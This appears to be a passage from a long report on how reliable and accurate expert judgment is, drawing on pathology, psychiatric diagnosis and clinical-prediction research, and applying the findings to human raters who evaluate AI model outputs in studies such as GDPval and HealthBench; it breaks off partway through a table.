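Many pathologists considered the test unfair. In a roundtable that Halasey moderated for the clinical laboratory magazine CLP, David Dabbs of the University of Pittsburgh said that medical practice never starts with "Here's one slide, tell me what you think." Pathologists normally have several slides, can order special stains and can ask a colleague. Elmore and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and said they had used a single slide to encourage participation. The objection is a good reason to think that pathologists do better in practice. But a rater who has twenty minutes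 with a model's answer and nobody to consult works under conditions more like the test than like normal medical practice.

An optional second opinion helps only if the pathologist asks for it. The pathologists said they would have wanted one for 2,451 of their readings, and 37% of those did not match the panel's diagnosis. Of the other 4,449 readings, 18%, or about 800, did not match. Even if consultation had corrected every reading in the first group, nearly half of the mismatches would have remained. Some hospitals avoid this problem by making review compulsory. At Dabbs's hospital, a second pathologist checks every core biopsy, whether the first called it benign or malignant.

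Another member of the roundtable, Eric Walk of Roche Diagnostics, objected that 95% of the participants had no fellowship training in breast pathology. That limits what we can conclude about specialists, but all the participants interpreted breast biopsies in their regular work.

The critics also complained that the test set contained too many hard cases. Atypia made up 30% of it but accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies. Elmore and colleagues had included extra cases of atypia and DCIS to get more precise estimates for them, and most participants who answered a follow-up survey said they always or often saw cases like these in their own practice. But the critics are right that the mix of cases affected the overall figure. According to The ASCO Post, when the researchers adjusted the results to the mix in ordinary practice, disagreement with the panel fell from about 25% to about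 8%. It fell because ordinary practice has more easy slides, not because the pathologists read any type of slide better. An overall agreement rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many of the items were easy.

The same adjustment made a diagnosis of atypia less trustworthy. The panel confirmed 74% of the atypia readings in the test set, but it would downgrade half of those made in ordinary practice. Suppose 1,000 biopsies include 600 benign cases and 100 cases of atypia. The pathologists in the test called 9.7% of benign slides atypia, which would produce 58 mistaken diagnoses. They recognized 48% of the true cases, which would produce 48 correct ones. When a condition is rare, a modest error rate on the common cases can produce more mistaken diagnoses of it than correct ones.

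### Specialists on the hardest cases

In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) gave 13 breast pathology experts from the United Kingdom and Ireland ten borderline biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. The experts only had to decide whether atypia was present. The decision affects care in Britain, where a woman with this type of atypia has a second procedure and then annual mammograms for five years, while a woman without it returns to routine screening.

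Pairs of experts agreed 64.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.22. The experts were unanimous on two cases and split seven to six on two others. After two meetings to discuss the features of each case, agreement rose to 77.2% and they were unanimous on four cases. On one case, they had favored atypia ten to three before the meetings, but afterwards the nine who gave an opinion rejected it six to three.

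These cases were selected because they were difficult, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 48% in the American test, but they do show that such cases are hard even for specialists. Differences in how strict pathologists are don't fully explain the disagreements either. When 49 US pathologists read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart, they repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer but only 53% of the time for atypia. Different pathologists agreed with each other on atypia 43% of the time. One pathologist reading twice therefore produced most of the disagreement that two pathologists would, so much of that disagreement must be occasion noise.

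### Two interviews with the same patient

Psychiatrists usually have no tissue to examine and rely on what a patient tells them. Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its manual of mental disorders, 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada tested the proposed diagnoses. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, without knowing any previous diagnosis, and then completed a computerized checklist of symptoms. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* describes how the researchers used stratified sampling and weighting to make the estimates more precise. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports the results, including these for adults:

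| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (includes dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.76 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
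| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

Kappa has a useful interpretation here. If a share P of patients receives a diagnosis, and the first clinician has just made it, the chance that the second clinician will make it too is

κ + P(1 − κ)

If the first clinician has not made a diagnosis, the chance that a second will make it is P(1 − κ), where P is the prevalence and κ is kappa. At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 42% of patients, with a kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that a second clinician would diagnose PTSD in 82% of the patients whom the first had diagnosed, and in 13% of the others. For major depression, with a prevalence of 36% and a kappa of 0.25, the percentages are 52% and 27%, so a second clinician would agree with a diagnosis of depression only about half the time.

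The low figure for depression was surprising, since the diagnosis is common and its criteria had not changed from the previous edition. Part II attributes the low agreement partly to patients with several disorders. One clinician may record depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, so they agree only on PTSD. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, adds that the criteria for depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

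### How reliable is reliable enough?

The DSM-5 figures looked poor compared with those for DSM-III, the 1980 edition, whose field trials reported a kappa of 0.81 for schizophrenia. Part of the difference comes from trial design. Earlier trials often had two clinicians judge the same material at the same time, according to Psychiatric News, the association's newspaper. If a patient mentions hearing voices in a recorded interview, both clinicians learn of it. In separate interviews, the patient may mention it to only one of them, so their diagnoses may differ even if both would have interpreted the symptom the same way.

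Agreement also depends on which patients are included and how they are interviewed. The DSM-IV trials used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians, while the DSM-5 trials admitted patients with several disorders or an unclear condition and let clinicians interview them as usual. Removing ambiguous patients raises kappa without making clinicians better at diagnosis. Standardized questions remove only some of the variation. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers asked 60 people the same standardized questions twice, about nine days apart. Kappa was 0.90 for PTSD but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

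Separate interviews can also make clinicians look less consistent than they are. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* points out that a patient's condition may change between interviews, or the patient may remember the first one and deliberately answer differently. Separate interviews are still the more realistic test of whether another clinic would give a patient the same diagnosis.

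Before the results came out, leaders of the DSM-5 task force called a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable. They argued that psychiatry shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine, and cited a kappa of about 0.4 for diagnosing skin infections. Psychiatric Times' *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (2012) accused them of asking psychiatrists to accept unreliability that had historically been unacceptable. Other critics noted that the skin infection researchers had themselves called their level of agreement poor. They also pointed out that the overall kappa was 0.66 for patients in the DSM-III trials who had separate interviews, which suggests that study design explains only part of the decline in agreement.

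In the trials, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" and one of 0.60 to 0.79 as "very good". Of the 23 diagnoses with adequate data, 14 were rated "good" or better, and Psychiatric News (2012) quoted the task force's chair, David Kupfer, praising the reliability of most diagnoses. In the 1970s, leading researchers had called agreement satisfactory only if kappa exceeded 0.7. Only one of the 23 diagnoses, major neurocognitive disorder, met that earlier standard.

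How reliable a diagnosis needs to be depends on its use, so no single cutoff can settle how much agreement is acceptable. A kappa of 0.4 may be enough to compare average outcomes in two large groups of patients, because random errors partly cancel out, but it is a weak basis for putting one person on a drug for years.

### Where disagreement gathers

In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Everyone who read a case had the same information, so differences between interviews could not cause disagreement. Two doctors still agreed only about 55% of the time, and experience made no significant difference. On typical cases of bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and depression, 88% to 94% of doctors chose the same diagnosis. But when a case written to meet the criteria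 for schizophrenia also included obsessive symptoms, 41% diagnosed OCD and 37% schizophrenia.

Dividing a continuum into categories is the cause of disagreement that is easiest to describe mathematically. In an editorial that CLP quotes, Nancy Davidson and David Rimm point out that breast tissue varies continuously from normal to invasive cancer, but doctors need distinct categories to prescribe treatment. Suppose each pathologist estimates a slide's severity with a normally distributed error (standard deviation of one unit) and calls the slide abnormal if the estimate is above a cutoff. Although their skill is the same for every slide, two such pathologists agree 96% of the time when the slide is two units from the cutoff, 73% when it is one unit away, and 50% when it is exactly at the cutoff.

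A narrow category in the middle is harder still, because errors can cross either boundary. If atypia covered a band two units wide, each pathologist would place a slide from the center of the band inside it only 68% of the time, and a slide at its edge 48% of the time. The American results are consistent with this, since all but eight of the 1,080 readings that differed from the panel on atypia fell into a neighboring category. In psychiatry, clinicians agreed much better on major neurocognitive disorder than on the mild form, which lies closer to normal aging. But boundaries can't explain every disagreement, because on 67 occasions a pathologist diagnosed DCIS or invasive cancer on a slide that the panel considered benign, skipping at least one category.

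Missing information also causes disagreement. One of the British and Irish cases had split the experts eight to five. Special stains and new sections then revealed abnormal cells that had been hard to see on the original slide, and the experts agreed that the case was atypical. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* cites research in which extra stains raised kappa for a common form of atypia from 0.34 to 0.5. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* notes that clinicians had to diagnose patients after a single interview, with little information from anyone else. Discussion may reveal that information is missing, but it can't supply that information on its own.

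Disagreement also arises when criteria leave room for interpretation. Some of the British and Irish experts took the loss of polarity, the normal orientation of cells, as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign that there was none. They could have agreed about what they saw and still given opposite diagnoses. The purpose of the diagnosis may also be unclear. Dabbs said that pathologists consider what their hospital will do next, and may report atypia instead of low-grade DCIS because they know that surgeons will then remove the whole lesion for examination. Elmore and colleagues hadn't told participants whether to consider treatment or judge by appearance alone. Raters asked to choose the "better" of two model answers face a similar ambiguity.

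Tighter rules can raise agreement without adding knowledge of the disease. El Sheikh and colleagues mention only one study with excellent agreement on the type of atypia they examined. Its participants had received written criteria, tutorials and an instruction to classify uncertain cases as "not atypical". That instruction makes everyone resolve doubts the same way, whether or not that way is right. El Sheikh and colleagues also suggest that a size cutoff might reduce disagreement "even if arbitrary". A shared convention can still be useful, because women with similar biopsies then get similar treatment.

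### When the reference standard is a consensus

The panel in the American test reached its diagnoses through the same kind of judgment that the researchers were testing. The three experts agreed on every case only because the procedure required them to keep discussing until they did. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' classifications do.

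Errors in a reference standard can raise or lower a rater's score. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the reference standard is right 90% of the time. A rater who is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will match it on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases and appear less accurate than she is. If she makes exactly the same mistakes as the standard, she will score 100%. A rater who is always right will score only 90%, because she will disagree with the standard whenever it is wrong. An imperfect standard can therefore rank a rater who shares its mistakes above one who makes none. That would be a serious flaw in a test of answers from an AI system that knows more than its judges.

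Elmore and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the panel. In 17 cases, the experts had initially disagreed and their final diagnosis differed from the one most participants chose. Replacing the panel's diagnosis with the participants' most common choice in those cases, or dropping the cases, made little difference. This shows that a few unusual panel diagnoses didn't cause the low agreement on atypia, but the panel could still be wrong on other cases if experts and participants shared a mistake.

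Low agreement also limits how accurate judgments can be, whatever the truth is, so we can know that many are wrong without knowing which ones. On the slide that 13 of 27 pathologists called atypia, at most 13 can have been right. If each of the British and Irish experts' ten cases had a correct answer and the larger group was always right, the experts' initial accuracy would still have been only 75%. If each of the nine psychiatric cases had one correct diagnosis and it was always the most popular one, the doctors would have been right about 66% of the time on average. That is almost exactly how often they matched the reference diagnoses, which Boberg and colleagues describe as points of comparison and not a definitive ground truth.

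Following patients over time can test diagnoses without relying on experts' opinions. Oster and colleagues give the example of mammography, where researchers can compare radiologists' readings with whether cancer develops within two years. Outcomes are a much weaker check on a diagnosis of atypia. In the roundtable, Walk cited a Mayo Clinic study that followed 698 women with atypia for an average of more than 12 years, during which 20% developed invasive cancer. The other 80% were not necessarily misdiagnosed, because atypia only indicates a higher risk of cancer.

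One woman's outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether her slide was read correctly. Suppose that 20% of women with atypia and 5% of women without it develop cancer over the same period, and that experts are evenly divided about a slide. If the woman develops cancer, the probability that she had atypia rises from 50% to 80%. If she doesn't, which is much more likely, it falls only to 46%. Treatment can weaken this evidence further, because removing the lesion or giving preventive drugs may stop a cancer that would otherwise have developed.

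In all ten British and Irish cases, the tissue removed in the follow-up procedure was benign and the first annual mammogram was normal. The researchers had selected the cases partly for those results, so they couldn't use the results to decide which experts had been right. One normal mammogram also can't rule out a cancer that might appear ten years later. With enough patients and time, researchers could compare cancer rates among women whom the panel and the participants classified differently and learn whose categories predict risk better, but they still couldn't determine whether the diagnosis for each slide was right.

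## When expertise makes a judgment accurate

A pathologist may never find out whether she read a borderline slide correctly. Other professionals predict outcomes that can be checked later, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or an applicant will do well in a job. Researchers can score these predictions and check whether a simple formula would have done better.

### Clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with formulas that always combined a few facts about each person in the same way. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. By 1989, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl returned to the question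 in *Science*, there were nearly 100 comparisons, and formulas had equaled or beaten the clinicians in virtually all of them.

A larger review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 found a less one-sided result. It compared formulas with human judgment across 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. As Kahneman and Klein summarize the results, formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

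Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts who combined the same kind of information in their heads. The experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organization. In criminal justice, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, analyzed 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of whether someone would offend. Scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgments did, and the result held after the researchers accounted for weaknesses in the studies.

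Medical diagnosis is the main exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) compared doctors with statistical rules for 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, although in nine of these the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in the other two, where it also raised more false alarms. In one study of 7,940 emergency patients, doctors identified 69% of those with a clot in the lungs and a standard rule identified 68%. Most of the studies were at risk of bias, most often because the people who settled the true diagnosis may have known the result they were checking. In many, researchers applied the rule afterwards and may already have known the true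 diagnosis, but that would tend to favor the rule.

One reason for the difference may be how the doctors gathered their information. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, they recorded findings in a structured form before judging, which could have directed their attention to the same signs the rule used. They had also examined the patients themselves. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. A doctor who examines a patient's swollen leg is collecting information as well as combining it, while a psychologist who receives a page of test scores is only combining it.

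### Goldberg's models of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether researchers could improve clinicians' judgments without knowing any of the right answers. He used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had looked at 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

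For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a regression equation that predicted the clinician's own ratings from the 11 scores. The equation was a model of how that person weighed the scores, and the patients' actual diagnoses played no part in it. He then compared the clinicians' ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses:

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
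| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |

The model beat the clinician it was based on in 86% of cases. The gain was small, but any gain is surprising because everything in the model came from the clinician. Goldberg's explanation is that a tired or distracted clinician may rate identical profiles differently from one week to the next, and these fluctuations can only lower her accuracy. The regression keeps her usual way of weighing the scores and removes the fluctuations.

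The result also held for patients the model had not seen. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model outperformed the clinician 72% of the time. But at one of the seven hospitals and clinics the patients came from, the typical clinician scored 0.20 and the typical model only 0.13.

Modeling a judge removes her inconsistency but keeps her misconceptions. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a mistaken belief about what a piece of information means, a model of their judgments will weigh it wrongly too. A reward model is also a model of human judges, so if the raters all overrate confident prose, the reward model will too.

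### Three limits on accuracy

Psychologists separate these sources of error with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. A judge cannot see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, such as test scores or symptoms. Researchers fit two regressions to the same cues, one that predicts the actual outcomes and one that predicts the judge's ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects the two:

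r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the outcome, or how closely the best weighted sum of the cues correlates with it.
- R_s is the judge's consistency, or how closely her ratings correlate with the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 if she weighs the cues in the same proportions as the best formula.
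- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the weighted sums miss, such as a cue that nobody recorded or two scores that mean more in combination.

When C is zero, accuracy is the product of predictability, consistency and matching, so a low value of any one limits accuracy. If the cues available to a rater correlate only 0.5 with quality, she cannot exceed an accuracy of 0.5, however carefully she works.

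With perfect weights and consistency, Goldberg's clinicians could have reached an accuracy of 0.46, the predictability of the diagnosis from the 11 scores. The typical match between their weights and the ideal ones was 0.68, which lowers that limit to 0.31, the accuracy of the typical model. Their consistency of 0.77 lowers it again to 0.24. Knowledge outside the weighted sums adds back about 0.05, which gives roughly the 0.28 that Goldberg observed. Inconsistency was therefore the smallest of the three limits. Most of the shortfall came from the test scores, which did not contain enough information to separate the two groups of patients.

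Averaging the 29 clinicians' judgments raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89 but raised matching only from 0.68 to 0.72. As with any panel of raters, averaging removed fluctuations but not errors the clinicians shared.

Across 259 judgment tasks from five decades of research, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.55. Predictability, consistency and matching were each about 0.8. Replacing the judges with models of themselves would have raised accuracy to about 0.64. C, which measures judges' extra knowledge, averaged only 0.05, but 0.17 for experts. Judges also did better when they had to find or assess the cues themselves. In tasks with more than three cues, their accuracy was 0.62 when they did this and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied the values. This fits the good results of doctors who examine their own patients.

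Knowing which cues to look at is much more important than weighting them precisely. Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, argued that even formulas with rough weights, chosen by intuition or set equal, predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. Suppose an outcome depends on two unrelated cues, and the first should count twice as much as the second. A judge who weights them equally has a matching score of 0.95, but if she ignores the first cue and uses only the second, her score falls to 0.45. Similarly, a rater who can't follow a proof may be missing the only cue that matters.

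After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts in these studies were more consistent than novices, but no better at weighing cues and no more accurate overall. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, where an expert's years of practice may not help much. In the learning experiments, practice improved accuracy, as did information about how the cues related to the outcome, but telling people the outcome after each judgment gave no detectable extra benefit. When outcomes are partly random, a single one is weak evidence of whether the judgment was sound, and these experiments lasted only about 100 trials on average.

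### When intuition deserves trust

Other researchers have found experts whose rapid judgments are excellent. Gary Klein studied such experts in their normal work, an approach called naturalistic decision making. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment. The two worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed.

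Klein's best-known subjects were commanders of firefighting crews. They usually thought of only one option, though he had expected them to compare two. They recognized the type of fire, imagined how a plan would play out, and adjusted it or moved on to another if they foresaw a problem. They could also pick up signs that a building was about to collapse. But researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinion, so these studies are better evidence of how respected commanders think than of how often they are right.

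Nurses in neonatal intensive care could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training program. A blood test can show that a nurse was right, which is stronger evidence than a reputation. But interviews about memorable cases can't show how often nurses suspect an infection that isn't there.

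Chess offers the clearest evidence, since players' results are public and each game has a winner. Masters recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which lets them find good moves without working through every possibility. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which masters and novices glanced at a board and then tried to recall it. Masters did much better when the position could have come from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed randomly, because they had learned the patterns of chess rather than acquired a better memory.

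Kahneman and Klein derived two conditions for skilled intuition from such cases and from Meehl's. First, the environment must contain valid cues, which are observable signs reliably related to what happens next. Second, the person must have been able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. By contrast, public information can hardly predict the price of a stock, because if it could, the price would already reflect it. Experts who made long-term political forecasts for the psychologist Philip Tetlock did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein think this was because the task was impossible.

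Cues can be valid without being infallible. A good poker player loses many hands, but her choices improve her odds and she can learn from thousands of deals. When cues are weak, a formula does better because it can detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people do worse than formulas in noisy environments but find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. They therefore reject the idea that Meehl's comparisons prove clinicians inept.

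Feedback can also mislead. Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked", and Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from him. An early twentieth-century physician predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. He didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Raters can face a milder version of this problem. If a developer rewards a rater for agreeing with her colleagues, she gets fast, regular feedback, but she learns from it to predict their judgments, and her agreement rate will go up whether or not those judgments are right.

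### Confidence and the edges of a skill

People can't easily tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality. Several weak signs that agree can make a person very sure. A model's answer in which every paragraph supports the same wrong conclusion could have that effect on a rater.

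Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, which combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians, still found a small correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. If half of all judgments were confident and half were correct, that correlation would mean 57.5% of the confident judgments were correct, compared with 42.5% of the others. The figures for the pathologists who read breast biopsies imply a similar correlation, about 0.17. A developer who kept only confident labels would gain some accuracy but still keep many errors.

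Most experts are skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may know whether a company will sell its products, but that doesn't tell her whether its shares are underpriced. Experts and the people who rely on them have trouble seeing where the skill ends, because the expert brings the same knowledge and professional manner to both kinds of task.

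Some professionals know where their skill ends. The engineers and weather forecasters Klein describes typically refused to make judgments outside their specialty. Kahneman and Klein suggest that they learned this from clear feedback and direct consequences for errors. A paid rater usually has neither, and she can't decline to judge when the interface requires her to choose between two outputs.

### Applying the conditions to raters

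Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest where people who judge AI outputs should be accurate, though the two were not writing about such people. The entries below are inferences from those conditions, and nobody has yet measured raters this way across all four tasks.

| Task | Are there valid cues? | Does the rater learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking short code with tests | Yes. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault, provided the test is correct. Cues are weaker for security flaws and for inputs that nobody tested. | Within seconds for anything the tests cover. Rarely for failures that appear months later. |
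| Checking a proof | Yes, in the steps themselves, for someone who can follow them. Fluent writing is a poor cue. | Seldom. A mathematician may hear from colleagues who find a gap, but a rater usually moves on to the next item. A proof checker could tell her at once. |
| Judging a diagnosis | It depends on the condition. An X-ray shows most fractures clearly, while experts split over borderline biopsies. | Sometimes in medical practice, through tests and follow-up. Almost never when the rater only reads a written case. |
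| Judging a research plan | A few. Known faults such as a missing control group are visible, but little in the plan shows whether the idea will work. | Years later, if at all, and practically never for a plan that nobody carried out. |

Feedback on research plans is also one-sided. Suppose a rater prefers plan A to plan B, and the laboratory carries out only plan A. If A fails, she may learn that she overrated it, but she will never find out whether B would have led to a breakthrough. Even a rater with thirty years of experience may have learned only about plans she overrated, not about good plans she rejected.

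The proof is a special case because it can be checked without relying on intuition. A mathematician who confirms that each line follows from the ones before it has good grounds for her verdict, even if nobody ever tells her whether she was right. The conditions matter more when she doesn't have time to check every line. With twenty minutes for twelve pages, she has to guess which steps to check, a skill she can only have learned by finding errors in earlier proofs. Errors in a model's proofs may also occur in different places from those in her students' work, so she could check the wrong pages based on her experience.

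The same person can meet the conditions for accuracy on one part of a judgment but not on another. A programmer may be excellent at telling whether a function will return the right value but have no track record of predicting which design will be easy to maintain in three years.

### Credentials and records

Developers often look for expert raters by checking degrees, job titles or years of experience. Larrick and Feiler define expertise differently, as knowledge that leads to superior performance a person can reproduce. In their example, an astrologer may reason fluently and consistently about the stars without ever making a correct prediction. Other astrologers might still consider her an expert. Early research also found that practicing clinical psychologists were no better than psychology students at making diagnoses.

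Years of experience are also a poor substitute for a track record. *Systematic review*, a paper on medical experience and quality of care, concluded that physicians who have practiced longer may be at risk of providing lower-quality care. Only one of the studies it covered (2%) found that performance improved with experience on every outcome. This doesn't show that practice makes doctors worse, because older doctors also trained longer ago, and some may not have kept up with newer guidelines. But a developer who hires by seniority can't assume that the most senior applicants are the most accurate.

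A credential is some evidence that an evaluator's judgments are accurate. Someone without medical training is unlikely to catch a subtle error in a drug regimen, and a medical degree shows that its holder once passed examinations with known answers. But it doesn't show how often she is right about the kind of output she will judge, under the conditions in which she will judge it. To find that out, the developer has to give her similar items for which a reference standard exists and count her errors.

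Measuring a rater's accuracy precisely takes many items. If a rater gets 16 out of 20 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. To reliably tell a rater who is right 85% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time, a developer would need to test each on about 900 items. This is feasible for short programs that come with tests. But if the items are twelve-page proofs that each take a specialist a week to check, checking 900 would take one specialist more than 17 years. The developer will be tempted to use shorter proofs instead, but those would measure only how well the rater judges short proofs.

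## How far experts agree about model outputs

In studies of AI models' office work, medical advice and mental health support, experts with relevant training often disagreed in their ratings, even in one study where they had more than an hour for each comparison. How a developer should respond depends on why the experts disagreed.

### How often experts agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models for OpenAI on work from 44 occupations. The tasks that people graded took a professional almost seven hours on average. Raters from the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled work products. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and a rater grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes. Two raters agreed 71% of the time.

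That figure includes partial agreement. The researchers scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0, and defined agreement as one minus the difference between two raters' scores. If one rater calls a tie and the other prefers the model's work, their agreement is therefore 0.5.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that raters can more easily tell these models' work from a professional's, but chance agreement may also account for part of the effect. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two raters who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39%, chance agreement would be 52%. As models approach the professional standard and their win rates near 50%, raw agreement could fall even if raters judge just as well as before.

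Medical studies often use a list of criteria instead of asking which answer is better. In the HealthBench data, physicians split 22.5% of the time on whether a response met a given criterion. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark from Alibaba, compared a group of 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, with a separate group of 45 more senior physicians. Both groups judged 11 models' answers to the same 250 cases against 30 criteria per case, which produced 82,500 pairs of verdicts.

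Zheng and colleagues report agreement as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for each verdict is twice the number of criteria to which both groups gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two groups used it. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model, with a mean of 0.772. Since each group marked about half the criteria as met, the mean corresponds to agreement on roughly 77% of them.

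Raw agreement in *ClinConsensus* is almost the same as in HealthBench, but chance explains less of it. HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, compared with 50% for the Chinese groups. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.37 for HealthBench and 0.54 for *ClinConsensus*.

Agreement was poorest in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists 90 minutes of joint training. Each then independently rated the same 360 model responses to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, using eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response stated the AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Under a common guideline, values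 below 0.40 indicate poor agreement.

An ICC can be low because raters disagree or because the items hardly differ. All 360 responses came from four models, and the psychiatrists' ratings of a response were typically about half a point from their average. If the responses were similar in quality, differences of that size could produce a low ICC. In either case, the psychiatrists' ratings are a poor guide to which of these responses is better.

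### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot replies that occasional use is usually fine. One physician approves the reply and another rejects it. There are at least four possible reasons:

- One of them has made an error, such as forgetting that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.
- Information is missing. The user didn't mention age or kidney function, so one physician pictured a healthy 40-year-old and the other an 80-year-old with kidney disease.
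- The criterion is vague. It asks whether the reply "mentions important risks", and only one physician thinks the word "occasional" is enough of a warning.
- Their professional values conflict. They agree on the facts, but one thinks a chatbot should send everyone on prescription drugs to a pharmacist, while the other thinks this would deprive too many people of useful advice.

More raters can average out random errors, added context can supply missing information, and a more precise rubric can clarify a vague criterion. If values conflict, somebody has to decide whose values the system should follow. The recorded verdicts look identical in all four cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell the cases apart.

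### Missing information

HealthBench provides the best evidence that missing information matters. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified its prompts by whether they contained uncertainty and, if so, whether more information could resolve it. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these groups in 8,526 cases:

| Type of prompt | Cases on which raters disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
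| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
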